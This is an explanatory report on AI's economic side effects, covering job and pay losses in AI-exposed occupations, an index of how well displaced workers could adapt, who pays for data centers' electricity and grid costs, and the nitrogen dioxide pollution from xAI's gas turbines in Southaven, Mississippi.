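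| Occupation | Claude use score | Change in employment | Change in real pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.25 | −11.5% | −12.7% |
| Editors | 0.25 | −5.9% | −5.9% |
| Technical writers | 0.47 | +14.2% | −0.9% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 0.36 | −17.2% | +1.9% |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.36 | −40.9% | −7.7% |
| Graphic designers | 0.37 | +1.1% | −0.9% |
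| Choreographers | 0.08 | −36.5% | −1.6% |

Writers lost both jobs and pay, as you would expect if AI were replacing them. But employment of technical writers grew, although people use Claude for a much larger share of technical writers' tasks than of other writers' tasks. Employment of choreographers fell by more than a third, though chatbots are not doing their work. Some of the losses in film and television may be due to the strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, which lasted for much of 2023, and to studios making fewer shows. The figures for small occupations are also very erratic. In the same data, fashion designers' real pay rose by 33% and radio announcers' fell by 52%.

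Better evidence about freelancers comes from the online marketplace Upwork. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers who sold writing services with others whose work ChatGPT affected less. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the writers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Freelancers with excellent records were also affected.

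These losses are small across the whole group, but they can be serious for a freelancer with only two or three clients. They came from the first version of ChatGPT, which wrote much worse than current models, so the effect today could be considerably larger. Freelancers have no employer who might keep them on out of loyalty or to avoid the cost of dismissing them. A client who switches to AI can stop sending assignments, and the lost work won't appear in any record of layoffs.

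### What would show that AI is the cause

Comparing occupations will probably never settle the question, because exposed occupations differ from others in too many ways, including employing more graduates, paying more and allowing more remote work. A closer test is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. AI World describes a study by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger that made this comparison using résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. From the first quarter of 2023, hiring of juniors slowed sharply at these firms, while senior employment kept growing.

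The timing is a problem because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, and few firms could have reorganized their work around it by then. Managers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. In that case AI still explains the lost openings, but managers' expectations mattered more than what it could actually do. Or the firms that invested early in AI may already have been cutting junior hiring for other reasons.

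Random assignment would distinguish between these possibilities. Dillon and colleagues gave AI tools to randomly chosen office workers and measured their hours. A large company could similarly give tools to randomly chosen branches a year before the others and count how many beginners each branch hires. This would still miss part of the effect, because a branch that becomes more efficient might take business from competitors, who would then hire fewer people.

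Even without experiments, hiring patterns can provide evidence of AI's effect. If AI is reducing youth hiring, the hiring should fall in an occupation after AI can do its tasks, and should fall more at firms that use AI for those tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some support for this in state data. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. But states with high AI use may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies or higher costs.

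If hiring picks up overall and the gap closes while AI use keeps rising, the slow labor market was probably the main cause. If hiring recovers for everyone except young people in jobs that AI automates, it will be much harder to attribute the gap to anything but AI. ADP's payroll records can show which of these happens, but ADP hides the firms' names, so researchers can't match a firm's hiring to its spending on AI.

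## Which workers could absorb a loss

Two people whose work is equally exposed to AI can be in very different positions if they lose it. A lawyer with a year's pay saved can wait for a suitable job, while a receptionist with a few hundred dollars may have to take the first one she finds. The most exposed occupations tend to pay well and require a degree, which leads some observers to think AI mainly threatens the advantaged, but exposure alone doesn't show who could absorb a loss.

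### The case that AI threatens the advantaged

Earlier automation hit assembly lines hard, while generative AI can do much of the work of lawyers, consultants and programmers. Morgan Stanley describes the households most exposed to it as "CHIC", short for college-educated, high-income and city-dwelling. According to Lichtenberg, the bank found that nearly 70% of workers in highly exposed occupations have a bachelor's degree, compared with about 10% in occupations with low exposure. Median pay in the highly exposed occupations is $97,000, more than twice that in the low-exposure ones.

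Anthropic's March 2026 labor market study found a smaller gap, with workers in the most exposed occupations earning 47% more than those with low exposure, according to People Matters, a human resources trade publication. The most exposed workers are also more likely to be older and female. Anthropic's measure ranks some lower-paid jobs, such as data entry, near the top for exposure.

The places most exposed to AI also look prosperous. Mark Muro of Brookings found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties were mainly urban areas that leaned left in the 2024 election. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University uses the term "Wired Belt", by analogy with the Rust Belt of declining factory towns. If the analogy holds, AI will leave many well-off professionals worse off.

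This argument is probably right about whose work AI can do. But experienced workers in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs so far, and the argument doesn't show how they would fare if they lost them.

### How the adaptive capacity index works

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates 356 occupations, which employ about 96% of American workers, on their workers' *adaptive capacity*, meaning their ability to get through a job loss and into new work with limited harm. The index combines savings, transferable skills, the density of the local job market and age.

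To measure savings, they use the median worker's *net liquid wealth*, which leaves out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracts unsecured debts such as credit card balances. They take the logarithm of this figure, so an increase from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as one from $10,000 to $100,000. That seems sensible, since someone without the first few thousand dollars might be unable to pay the rent.

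For skills, Manning and Aguirre compare how important O\*NET rates various skills and activities in each pair of occupations, and give the pair a similarity score of up to 1. An occupation's transferability is its average similarity to the others, with more weight on those that are large or that the government expects to grow by 2034:

T = Σ [E × (1 + g) × s] ÷ Σ [E × (1 + g)]

Here E is the number of jobs in another occupation, g is its expected growth and s is its similarity score. Suppose a clerk could move into only two occupations. One has 100,000 jobs, is expected to grow by 10% and has a similarity score of 0.9. The other has 300,000 jobs, no expected growth and a similarity score of 0.5. Her transferability is (110,000 × 0.9 + 300,000 × 0.5) ÷ 410,000, or about 0.61. Without the growth it would be 0.60, so growth forecasts have little effect on the score unless they are large.

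The third measure is the number of workers per square mile where people in the occupation live, since a dense job market offers more alternatives. The fourth is the share of workers aged 55 or older, which counts against an occupation because older people tend to have more trouble finding new work.

Manning and Aguirre express each measure in standard deviations from the average, reverse the sign for age and take the mean of all four. An occupation that is one standard deviation above average in both savings and its share of older workers, and average on the other two measures, gets (1 + 0 + 0 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0. They then rank the occupations from 0 to 100%. A score of 75% means that workers in the occupation have, on average, more adaptive capacity than 75% of American workers.

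The equal weights are a judgment, and nobody has shown that an older workforce cancels out good savings. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, a comment on an earlier draft, Papanikolaou (2025) recommended basing the weights on evidence about what helps people withstand a job loss. He also suggested a version that counts home equity, the main form of saving for many households. Manning and Aguirre built the index in several other ways and found the same broad pattern, although the scores of individual occupations depend more on the method.

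### Who is exposed and poorly placed

The most exposed quarter of occupations employs 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million, or 71%, work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, that share would be about half. Another 6.1 million work in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and the remaining 4.5 million fall in between.

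Savings are the main reason exposed workers do well on the index. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings, 0.43 with density and 0.23 with transferable skills, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Exposed occupations have a slightly larger share of older workers, which lowers their scores.

Some occupations with similar exposure end up at opposite ends of the index:

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
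|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97% | 79,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30% | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal and executive | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |

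All 6.1 million workers in the exposed and poorly placed group belong to ten occupations. General office clerks and secretaries make up more than two thirds of them. About 86% of the group are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings report on the same research (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). That would be some 5.2 million women.

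Roughly 36 million American workers are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, meaning they would cope worst with a job loss. About 30 million of them work outside the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Chatbots are less likely to replace them, but they would have little protection if AI-controlled robots took over their work or if displaced clerks began competing with them for jobs.

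### Why the count varies

The online abstract of Manning and Aguirre's published version, a chapter in the 2026 book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, puts the exposed and poorly placed group at only 3.3 million. The abstract refers to 300 occupations and seems to describe an earlier draft. The chapter's text, dated January 9, 2026, covers 356 occupations and gives 6.1 million, as does the Brookings report of January 21, so 6.1 million is probably the newer figure. The book's editors give 7.2 million in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*.

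The additional occupations probably account for much of the difference between 3.3 and 6.1 million. They add workers and also change how every occupation ranks. Small changes in rank matter a lot because 3.8 million of the 6.1 million workers are in three occupations that score between 22% and 24%, just below the cutoff for the bottom quarter. If general office clerks scored 26% instead of 22%, the total would fall to 3.6 million. If the cutoff were just above 30%, the group would also include receptionists and a few smaller occupations, and the total would be 7.4 million. The claim that several million clerical workers are exposed and poorly placed to absorb a loss is safer than any one of these numbers.

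### Where vulnerable workers live

The largest shares of vulnerable workers are mostly outside the big cities that people associate with AI. Across 927 metropolitan areas and smaller urban centers, the share of workers who are both highly exposed and in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity averages 3.9% and ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%. The share is high in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. Universities and state governments employ many clerks and secretaries there. If one of these institutions cut its office staff, those laid off would be looking for similar work in the same small town at once.

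The share of vulnerable workers is below average in San Jose (2.9%) and Seattle (3.1%), although exposure to AI is high there. But the share varies only modestly between places, from 3.1% to 5.2% in nine out of ten areas, and large cities still have the largest numbers of vulnerable workers. An urban county that is rich on average can also have thousands of receptionists who are not rich.

### Shares as a cushion

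Morgan Stanley's economists, led by Heather Berger, think affluent Americans "may be safer than advertised" because they own so many shares. Equity wealth is six times annual labor income for the top fifth of earners and about equal to it for the bottom 40%. In Lichtenberg's description of the bank's model, a top-earning household needs its portfolio to rise by 4% to offset a 1% fall in labor income.

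A much smaller rise might seem to be enough. If a household earns $200,000 and owns $1.2 million in shares, a 1% pay cut costs it $2,000 a year. A 4% rise in the value of its shares adds $48,000, enough to replace the lost pay for 24 years.

The 4% makes sense if the aim is to keep the household's spending steady and people spend only a small part of any gain in wealth each year. To replace $2,000 of spending out of a $48,000 gain, the household must spend about 4 cents of every dollar gained, if it would otherwise cut its spending by the full $2,000. If it would cut only half as much, about 2 cents would be enough.

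By the same rule, a household in the bottom 40% would need its shares to rise by about 25% to offset a 1% pay cut. The rule also implies that rising share prices can make up for slow raises much more easily than for a layoff. Even a household in the top fifth would need a 40% rise to offset a 10% pay cut, and a 400% rise to offset the loss of all its labor income. Someone who loses her job would have to sell shares instead of living on the gains. She could search for work for a long time if she had six years' pay in shares, but with one year's pay she would use up most of what she has.

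These ratios describe whole income groups, and the richest households raise the average. Households headed by people over 55 hold 79% of the shares and mutual funds, so a well-paid programmer of 32 may have few or none. The index also leaves out older shareholders' option to retire. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management finds that stock gains have let some older workers retire who could not have afforded it before. For these workers, the difficulty of finding another job at their age matters less.

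Shares can help insure workers against AI. Morgan Stanley expects AI-related companies to provide nearly 40% of earnings growth in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 2026 and 2027. If those companies prosper by selling software that replaces office workers, an office worker who owns their shares recovers some of her loss. This insurance would fail if AI disappointed investors and the fall in share prices caused a recession, because she could then lose both her savings and her job. People without shares would face the same layoffs without any such insurance.

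### What a layoff costs over time

The invented firm with 100 clerks dismissed ten people, who each lost $25,000 before finding an equally good job. Real layoffs often cost workers more, because the next job tends to pay less. In their research review, Manning and Aguirre cite studies in which earnings stayed lower for more than a decade and incomes were unstable for 15 to 20 years. One study also found higher mortality among people who had lost their jobs. If a clerk who had earned $50,000 a year spent six months out of work, then took a job paying 10% less and never caught up, she would lose another $50,000 over the next ten years, bringing her total loss to $75,000.

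Older workers tend to have larger losses. The economist Henry Farber found that Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. Another study found that older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as younger ones. Young workers lose earnings too. In a study of young men, earnings were 18.3% lower soon after a job loss and still 9.1% lower five years later.

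Recovery also depends on a worker's next job. Within seven years, workers who moved into more demanding occupations had caught up with what they would otherwise have earned, but those who moved into less demanding ones never did. Training can help, and *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* puts its average return for exposed workers at about $1,470 a quarter.

Savings mainly help people get by while they look for a new job. Raj Chetty found that people with more savings suffer less financial distress after a job loss and can search for longer. In another study, severance payments worth two months' earnings gave people time to search but didn't lead to noticeably better pay. A laid-off marketing manager's savings may keep her from falling behind on the mortgage, but they can't guarantee that she will earn as much again.

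Studies disagree about whether education reduces the loss. One found that workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages after displacement, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school, perhaps because the graduates had more skills that only their old employer needed. Swedish research found smaller losses among the better educated. If the 20% figure is right, a professional earning $97,000 would still earn $77,600 after displacement, and so could lose far more money than a clerk and still be better off.

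Most of this evidence comes from layoffs in particular firms or places, when other employers were still hiring for similar work. AI could affect many related occupations at once. A financial analyst's skills transfer easily to other analytical jobs, which raises her score on the index, but those jobs are also exposed to AI. If firms stopped hiring for all of them, she might have to look for work that used little of her training. The index probably overstates how well professionals would cope with displacement on that scale.

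### Why averages hide vulnerable people

An occupation's score for adaptive capacity can be a poor guide to how well an individual worker would adapt. Computer network architects score 99%. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Both get the same score, although the second would probably have a much harder time after losing the job.

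Savings vary just as much within occupations. An occupation with median savings of $60,000 could include thousands of people with no savings, such as single parents or people with large medical bills. The median is also less reliable for some occupations, because the index includes those with as few as 15 survey respondents. The index leaves out a partner's income, which could support some secretaries through a long job search.

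An occupation can grow while the people already in it earn less. Papanikolaou and three colleagues found that between 1980 and 2010, technologies that helped American workers with non-routine work raised employment in the affected occupations. Newcomers earned more, but the earnings of existing workers fell modestly. The losses were largest for older workers and for those who earned more than others in the same occupation and industry, perhaps because their higher pay reflected skills that the new technology made less valuable. If AI follows this pattern, some senior professionals will earn less even as employment in their occupations grows.

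The index also provides little information about people who have not yet found a first job. It treats a young workforce as an advantage, because young people can change occupations more easily. But the clearest losses so far are among people in their early twenties who can't get into exposed occupations, and many of them have no occupation to score. They have had little time to save, and research on people who graduate into recessions finds that a bad start can lower earnings for years. Papanikolaou points out that future earnings make up a much larger part of a young person's wealth than of an older worker's, so even a small permanent cut in pay can cost a 23-year-old more over her career than a layoff costs someone close to retirement.

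## Who pays for data centers' electricity and what host areas gain

AI can raise a household's electricity bill even if nobody in it has a job exposed to AI, because the household may share a grid with data centers. Data centers used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, and *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites projections of 9% to 17% by 2030. Data centers also run video streaming, online storage and many other services, so AI accounts for only part of their effect on bills.

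### How a data center can raise a household's bill

In much of the United States, power plants sell electricity in a wholesale market. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first, stops when it has enough, and pays every plant the price of the last one it needs. Suppose a new data center forces the operator to use a plant that charges $50 per megawatt-hour, when the most expensive plant it needed before charged $40. Everyone who buys power in that market then pays $50, including the utilities that supply households.

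Some regions also have a *capacity market*, in which utilities pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, whether or not they run. The grid operator sets the price at an auction based on forecast demand, so planned data centers can raise household bills before they are built. According to Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026), this has already happened in PJM, the largest American grid, which supplies 65 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia.

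A large data center may also need new power lines and substations. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review supported by Google's charitable arm, describes how state regulators let a utility recover these costs and earn a return on its investment, so it can earn more by building more. Regulators then divide the total among households, businesses and large industrial users, often by each group's share of electricity use when total demand peaks. They update these shares only from time to time, so households can pay too much for a while when data centers grow quickly.

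### One substation, two ways to pay for it

Suppose a utility serves 120,000 households, which together draw 300 megawatts (MW) at the peak, and businesses that draw another 200 MW. A new 100 MW data center needs a line and substation that cost $6 million a year to finance and maintain. The regulator could charge the data center the full $6 million. Or it could spread the cost over all *ratepayers*, the households and businesses that pay the utility's charges, according to their share of the new 600 MW peak. The data center would then pay $1 million, the other businesses $2 million and the households $3 million, or $25 a year per household.

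The data center also helps pay for the existing grid. Say this grid costs $150 million a year, however much power people use. Before the data center arrived, households accounted for 300 of 500 MW of demand, so they paid $90 million, or $750 each. The data center raises total demand to 600 MW, so households now pay $75 million, or $625 each, which is $125 less.

If the new demand raises the wholesale price by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a household that uses 900 kWh a month pays $108 more a year.

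| Change in a household's yearly bill | Data center pays for the substation | All ratepayers share it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing grid | −$125 | −$125 |
| New line and substation | $0 | +$25 |
| Wholesale power | +$108 | +$108 |
| Total | −$17 | +$8 |

In this example, whether households gain or lose depends on the rule for who pays for one substation. If the wholesale price rose by 2 cents instead, they would lose under either rule. If the data center closed after a few years and no contract required it to keep paying, each household would lose its $125 saving and owe $30 a year for a substation that nobody needed.

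### When new demand has lowered bills

Until recently, the savings from sharing fixed costs may have outweighed the added costs in much of the country. Watten and colleagues estimate that between 2015 and 2024, a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. For the average customer, data center growth from 2019 to 2024 would have made prices about 6% lower than without that growth. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from electric utilities.

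A simple comparison of states would not show this, because companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore predicted each state's data center growth from the length of its highways in the 1947 plan for the interstate system, since nobody drew those routes with today's electricity prices in mind. The method works only if, after accounting for population and economic output, highway length is linked to electricity prices only through data centers. That seems doubtful, because large, thinly populated states have long highways and often cheap wind power too. Highway length is also a rather weak predictor of data center growth, though the finding holds up in a statistical test designed for weak predictors.

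Other research finds small price increases, mainly at small utilities. In *Data Center Growth*, a 2026 presentation on policy choices for Utah, Hiatt reports that doubling a utility's data center capacity is associated with a 0.65% rise in residential prices. The rise is concentrated at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, and Hiatt found no significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of Americans.

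Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, studied counties before and after their first data center opened. They could isolate the effect on electricity prices only where a utility served a fairly small area, and prices there rose by about 5%. Beer and colleagues break this down into increases of 6.6% for industrial customers and 3.6% for both households and commercial customers. A 3.6% increase adds $5.40 to a household's $150 monthly bill. Yue told KERA News' *Are data centers actually going to help the economy?* (2026) that they did not find the doubling or tripling of prices that some reports describe.

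This pattern makes sense, since a small utility has fewer customers to share the cost of a new substation. But the median data center in Yue and Zeng's study drew only 10 MW when it opened, and companies now plan sites that need hundreds of megawatts. The study's 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a site that large would affect a rural cooperative.

The data center industry often answers that data centers cover the cost of serving them. Beer and colleagues, whose report the Data Center Coalition funded, found no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers. An Amazon-funded study by their consulting firm, E3, found that each of four Amazon sites paid its utility an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. These findings don't settle whether data centers raise other people's bills, because a data center can pay for every line and substation it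 uses and still push up the wholesale price that its neighbors pay.

### What happens when power is scarce

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled how electricity costs in Texas would change if companies built all 371 data centers announced for the state, which would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kWh between May and October, or about $15 a month for a household using 900 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 1.12 cents of this increase and transmission lines for 0.52 cents.

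The data centers would pay about $0.82 billion of the lines' $2.72 billion annual cost. The increase for households would be 1.87 cents if the data centers paid none of that cost, and still 1.12 cents if they paid all of it. In this model, the division of grid costs matters less than whether the state adds enough power in the right places.

Zhou and colleagues do not offer these figures as a forecast. Companies will probably not build every project they have announced, and some will generate their own power. But even with only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale increase is still 0.67 cents. The total ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across the five years of weather they tested. Modeling Texas's rules for prices during shortages differently more than doubled the wholesale increase in one year's weather and lowered it in another's.

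Households in the PJM grid region are already paying for data centers. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $7.3 billion, or 45%, of the cost of the summer 2025 capacity auction to data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025). The total attributed to data centers for that auction and the previous one was $16.1 billion. Spread over two years and 65 million people, that is about $124 a year per person, though businesses pay part of it directly. Beer and colleagues more cautiously attribute about half of the price jump between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growing demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to plant closures, new market rules and other changes.

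The higher capacity charges took effect in June 2025, after the period Watten and colleagues studied. They warn that supply limits could reverse their result, and this seems to have happened in PJM. E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices* contrasts PJM, where the grid was already congested, with a state where new data centers and other large users absorbed surplus wind power and prices fell.

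### The $4.3 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of what PJM's customers pay for grid connections comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Its *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) puts the figure at $4.3 billion for projects approved in 2024 in Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia. These projects served only to connect data centers. The group's *Data centers are already increasing your energy bills* adds that many single connections cost between $25 million and $100 million.

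Ratepayers repay the $4.3 billion cost of building these connections over many years. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes in a policy brief that utilities passed these costs on to customers "in 2024 alone", which could be misread as meaning that customers paid the full amount that year. In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, the yearly charge for new lines is about 8.4% of their construction cost. At that rate, ratepayers would pay about $365 million a year for the 2024 projects, a twentieth of the $7.3 billion in capacity costs, although each later year's projects would add to it.

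Even that may be too high. Beer and colleagues report that the group counted 130 projects and that the utilities' filings described only six of them as costing other customers nothing. But the filings did not show whether data centers had repaid some of the remaining costs through special contracts. Data centers also pay a share of the common charges. The estimate is good evidence that PJM's rules let connection costs reach households, but weaker evidence of how much households end up paying.

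### Jobs and wages in host counties

Counties accept data centers largely because they hope to gain jobs. Yue and Zeng compared the change in employment after a county's first data center opened with the change in similar counties without one. Over the first three years, host counties gained an average of about 0.9% in jobs, 1.1% in wages and 1% in business establishments. Over a longer period, the gains grew to 3.5% in jobs, 5% in wages and 4.7% in establishments, and household income rose by 1.9%.

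Nearly all of this went to metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. Elsewhere the effects on jobs and wages were negligible, though Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* mentions a small fall in rural unemployment. Cities already have electricians, equipment suppliers and restaurants that can profit from a project, while in rural counties many of the specialists come from elsewhere and take their pay home.

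The long-run figure looks too large to come from the data center alone. In a county with 100,000 jobs, 3.5% is 3,500 jobs, while the median data center in the study drew only 10 MW and a rural one often has fewer than 100 permanent workers. Counties that later attracted more data centers gained more. Companies may also have picked places that were about to grow anyway, which Yue and Zeng acknowledge they can't fully rule out.

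Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* supports this suspicion. It reports that counties with data centers were already growing faster than others before the centers were built. After adjusting for that, it estimates a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, with no change in wages. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also finds lasting gains in employment, so the benefit is probably real, though hundreds of jobs seem more plausible than thousands for a typical county.

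Both studies also find higher house prices, and Brookings puts the increase at 2% to 5%. This benefits homeowners but hurts people who want to buy a home, and probably renters too.

If Yue and Zeng's averages were right, most host counties would gain much more in income than they lost to higher electricity bills. A household earning $80,000 would gain about $1,500 a year from a 1.9% rise in income and lose about $65 from a 3.6% rise in a $150 monthly bill. But a retired couple on a fixed income would get only the higher bill, and so would many residents of a rural county where the jobs never came.

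### What the tax breaks buy

Hiatt counts 38 states with tax incentives specifically for data centers. Texas forgoes about $3.3 billion in tax revenue a year, and Virginia, Ohio and Georgia each forgo more than $1 billion. In return, states often require very few permanent jobs. Illinois required 20 jobs per data center, and 22 of the 27 subsidized centers created exactly 20. Construction temporarily employs many more people. The jobs promised at one campus in Eagle Mountain, Utah, include more than 2,000 in construction and about 100 permanent ones.

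A state's total tax loss divided by its permanent jobs would not give the true cost of a job, because some data centers would have come without the tax break and others would not. If a center would have gone elsewhere, the state has lost no tax that it would otherwise have collected. The cost per additional permanent job is therefore roughly

(T ÷ J) × (1 − b) ÷ b

where T is the tax forgone per center, J is the number of permanent jobs per center and b is the share of centers that came because of the tax break. Suppose a state exempts $500 million of computers from a 6% sales tax and gets 20 jobs per center. T is then $30 million, and T ÷ J is $1.5 million. If half the centers came because of the exemption, each additional job costs $1.5 million. If three quarters did, the cost is $500,000, and if only a quarter did, it is $4.5 million. The exemption may also apply again each time the owner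 replaces the computers.

Nobody can observe the share b directly. Evaluators for Georgia used a significantly different share from the one in a 2022 study, partly because no records of how companies used the exemption existed in 2022. The formula also leaves out construction work and other taxes. Property tax can raise a lot of money where a county has not waived it. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, relies on them for a large part of its budget.

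### The burden on low-income households

Poor households spend a larger share of their income on electricity than rich ones do. The increase that Zhou and colleagues modeled for Texas would cost a household using 900 kWh a month about $89 from May to October. That is 0.44% of a $20,000 income and 0.04% of a $200,000 income. The richer household probably uses more power, but rarely ten times as much. Renters also have less freedom than owners to cut their bills by adding insulation or solar panels.

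Some projections are much higher. NRDC's *Rising Demand from Data Centers Driving Reliability, Cost Concerns* estimates that PJM's capacity costs could add $70 a month to the average household's bill, or 4.2% of a $20,000 annual income. NRDC is an environmental campaign group, and its estimate assumes that capacity prices reach a higher limit in 2028 and that capacity costs total $163 billion through 2033.

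Data centers are only one reason electricity costs more. Residential prices rose by 6% in 2025, or 2.6% after inflation. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity affordability and load growth* lists fuel and wholesale costs as a cause in 21 states, local distribution costs in 16 and storm repairs in nine. A low-income family in California may be paying more mostly because of wildfire damage and prevention.

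Low-income households also have little influence over how regulators divide the costs. Utilities know far more about their own expenses than regulators and customer advocates do. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that this imbalance hurts lower-income households most. These households are also among the least likely to use AI at work or own shares in the companies that sell it.

### Which rules leave residents better off

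Residents do best where the grid has power to spare and the data center pays for its own connection, contributes to the cost of the existing grid, and guarantees a minimum payment for long enough to cover what the utility built for it. Many utilities have recently introduced special rates with similar terms. A metropolitan county that also collects property tax on the buildings has a good chance of gaining overall.

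Residents are more likely to subsidize a data center where the utility spreads the cost of connecting it across all customers, as in PJM, or where regulators divide costs using old demand figures. Weak oversight adds to the risk. Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark* warns that Mississippi households could be paying for data centers because the legislature has removed standard ratepayer protections. If the host county has also given up most of the tax revenue in return for 20 jobs, it gains little to offset the higher bills.

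No county can control the wholesale price, however. A family in New Jersey can pay more because of data centers in Virginia but get none of Virginia's property tax. The most direct remedy is to build more power plants where the demand is. In Zhou and colleagues' model, allowing new gas plants beside the Texas data centers cut the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kWh. But the model placed gas plants at 44 of the 51 sites where data centers connect to the grid, so some of the people who saved on electricity would live near a new source of air pollution.

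## Who lives with data centers' pollution and water use

In Southaven, Mississippi, a suburb of Memphis, Tennessee, people live beside a gas plant built to power AI. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs dozens of gas turbines there and sends the electricity across the state line to its Colossus 2 data center. The plant is probably the best-documented case of local pollution from AI.

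### The turbines in Southaven

xAI had used unpermitted turbines before. In 2024 it opened Colossus 1 in an old factory in South Memphis, where residents' cancer risk is four times the national average, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, a statement by the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse. Thermal images from April 2025 showed more than 30 unpermitted turbines running there. Sainz (2025) reported that June that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, intended to sue. xAI removed the turbines after it obtained a permit for 15 permanent ones.

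In August 2025 xAI began installing turbines in Southaven because the grid couldn't supply Colossus 2 as soon as the company wanted. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that state regulators counted 46 turbines in May 2026 and 69 by July. Together they could produce about 1,775 megawatts, as much as some of the state's largest power plants. Besides users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the turbines serve Anthropic, which has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two Colossus sites.

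Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake. Her husband, a landscaper, makes $21 an hour. Their mortgage is about $500 a month, and she doubts they could afford to live anywhere else. A family with more money could leave, and Collinsworth had this kind of protection in mind when he called optimism a privilege.

### What the satellites show

Burning fuel produces nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and helps form smog and fine particles. The plant doesn't publish hourly emissions, and the nearest official monitor for the gas is about 25 km away. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from space to compare nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines with levels in a surrounding area, on the same days and hours in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

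Compared with the surrounding area, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half its earlier average between April and July 2026. In August and September, the increase was about 2.4 times as large. In data from a second satellite, the rise was more unusual than any other at 656 American urban locations in any year since 2020.

The turbines are by far the most likely cause. The increase grew as more of them arrived, and it extended downwind. Two other gas plants nearby could have caused it only if they had emitted about 75 times as much as they did. But satellites measure all the gas in the lower atmosphere above a place, so the figures don't measure exactly how much more people breathe at street level.

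Qiang and colleagues estimate from the turbines' models and running time that the plant emitted nitrogen oxides at a rate of about 1,900 metric tons a year between April and July. Other published figures are higher. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reports a Reuters calculation that 30 of the turbines alone could emit close to 2,500 short tons (about 2,270 metric tons) if they ran all year at 80% of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged figure of over 5,000 tons, which is probably also an estimate of what the plant could emit, though actual emissions may have risen since July.

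### Who breathes the exhaust

About 116,000 people, two thirds of them in Tennessee, live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found a marked increase. Of them, 76% are Black and 27% live in poverty, compared with 52% and 18% in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and 33% and 10% in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven.

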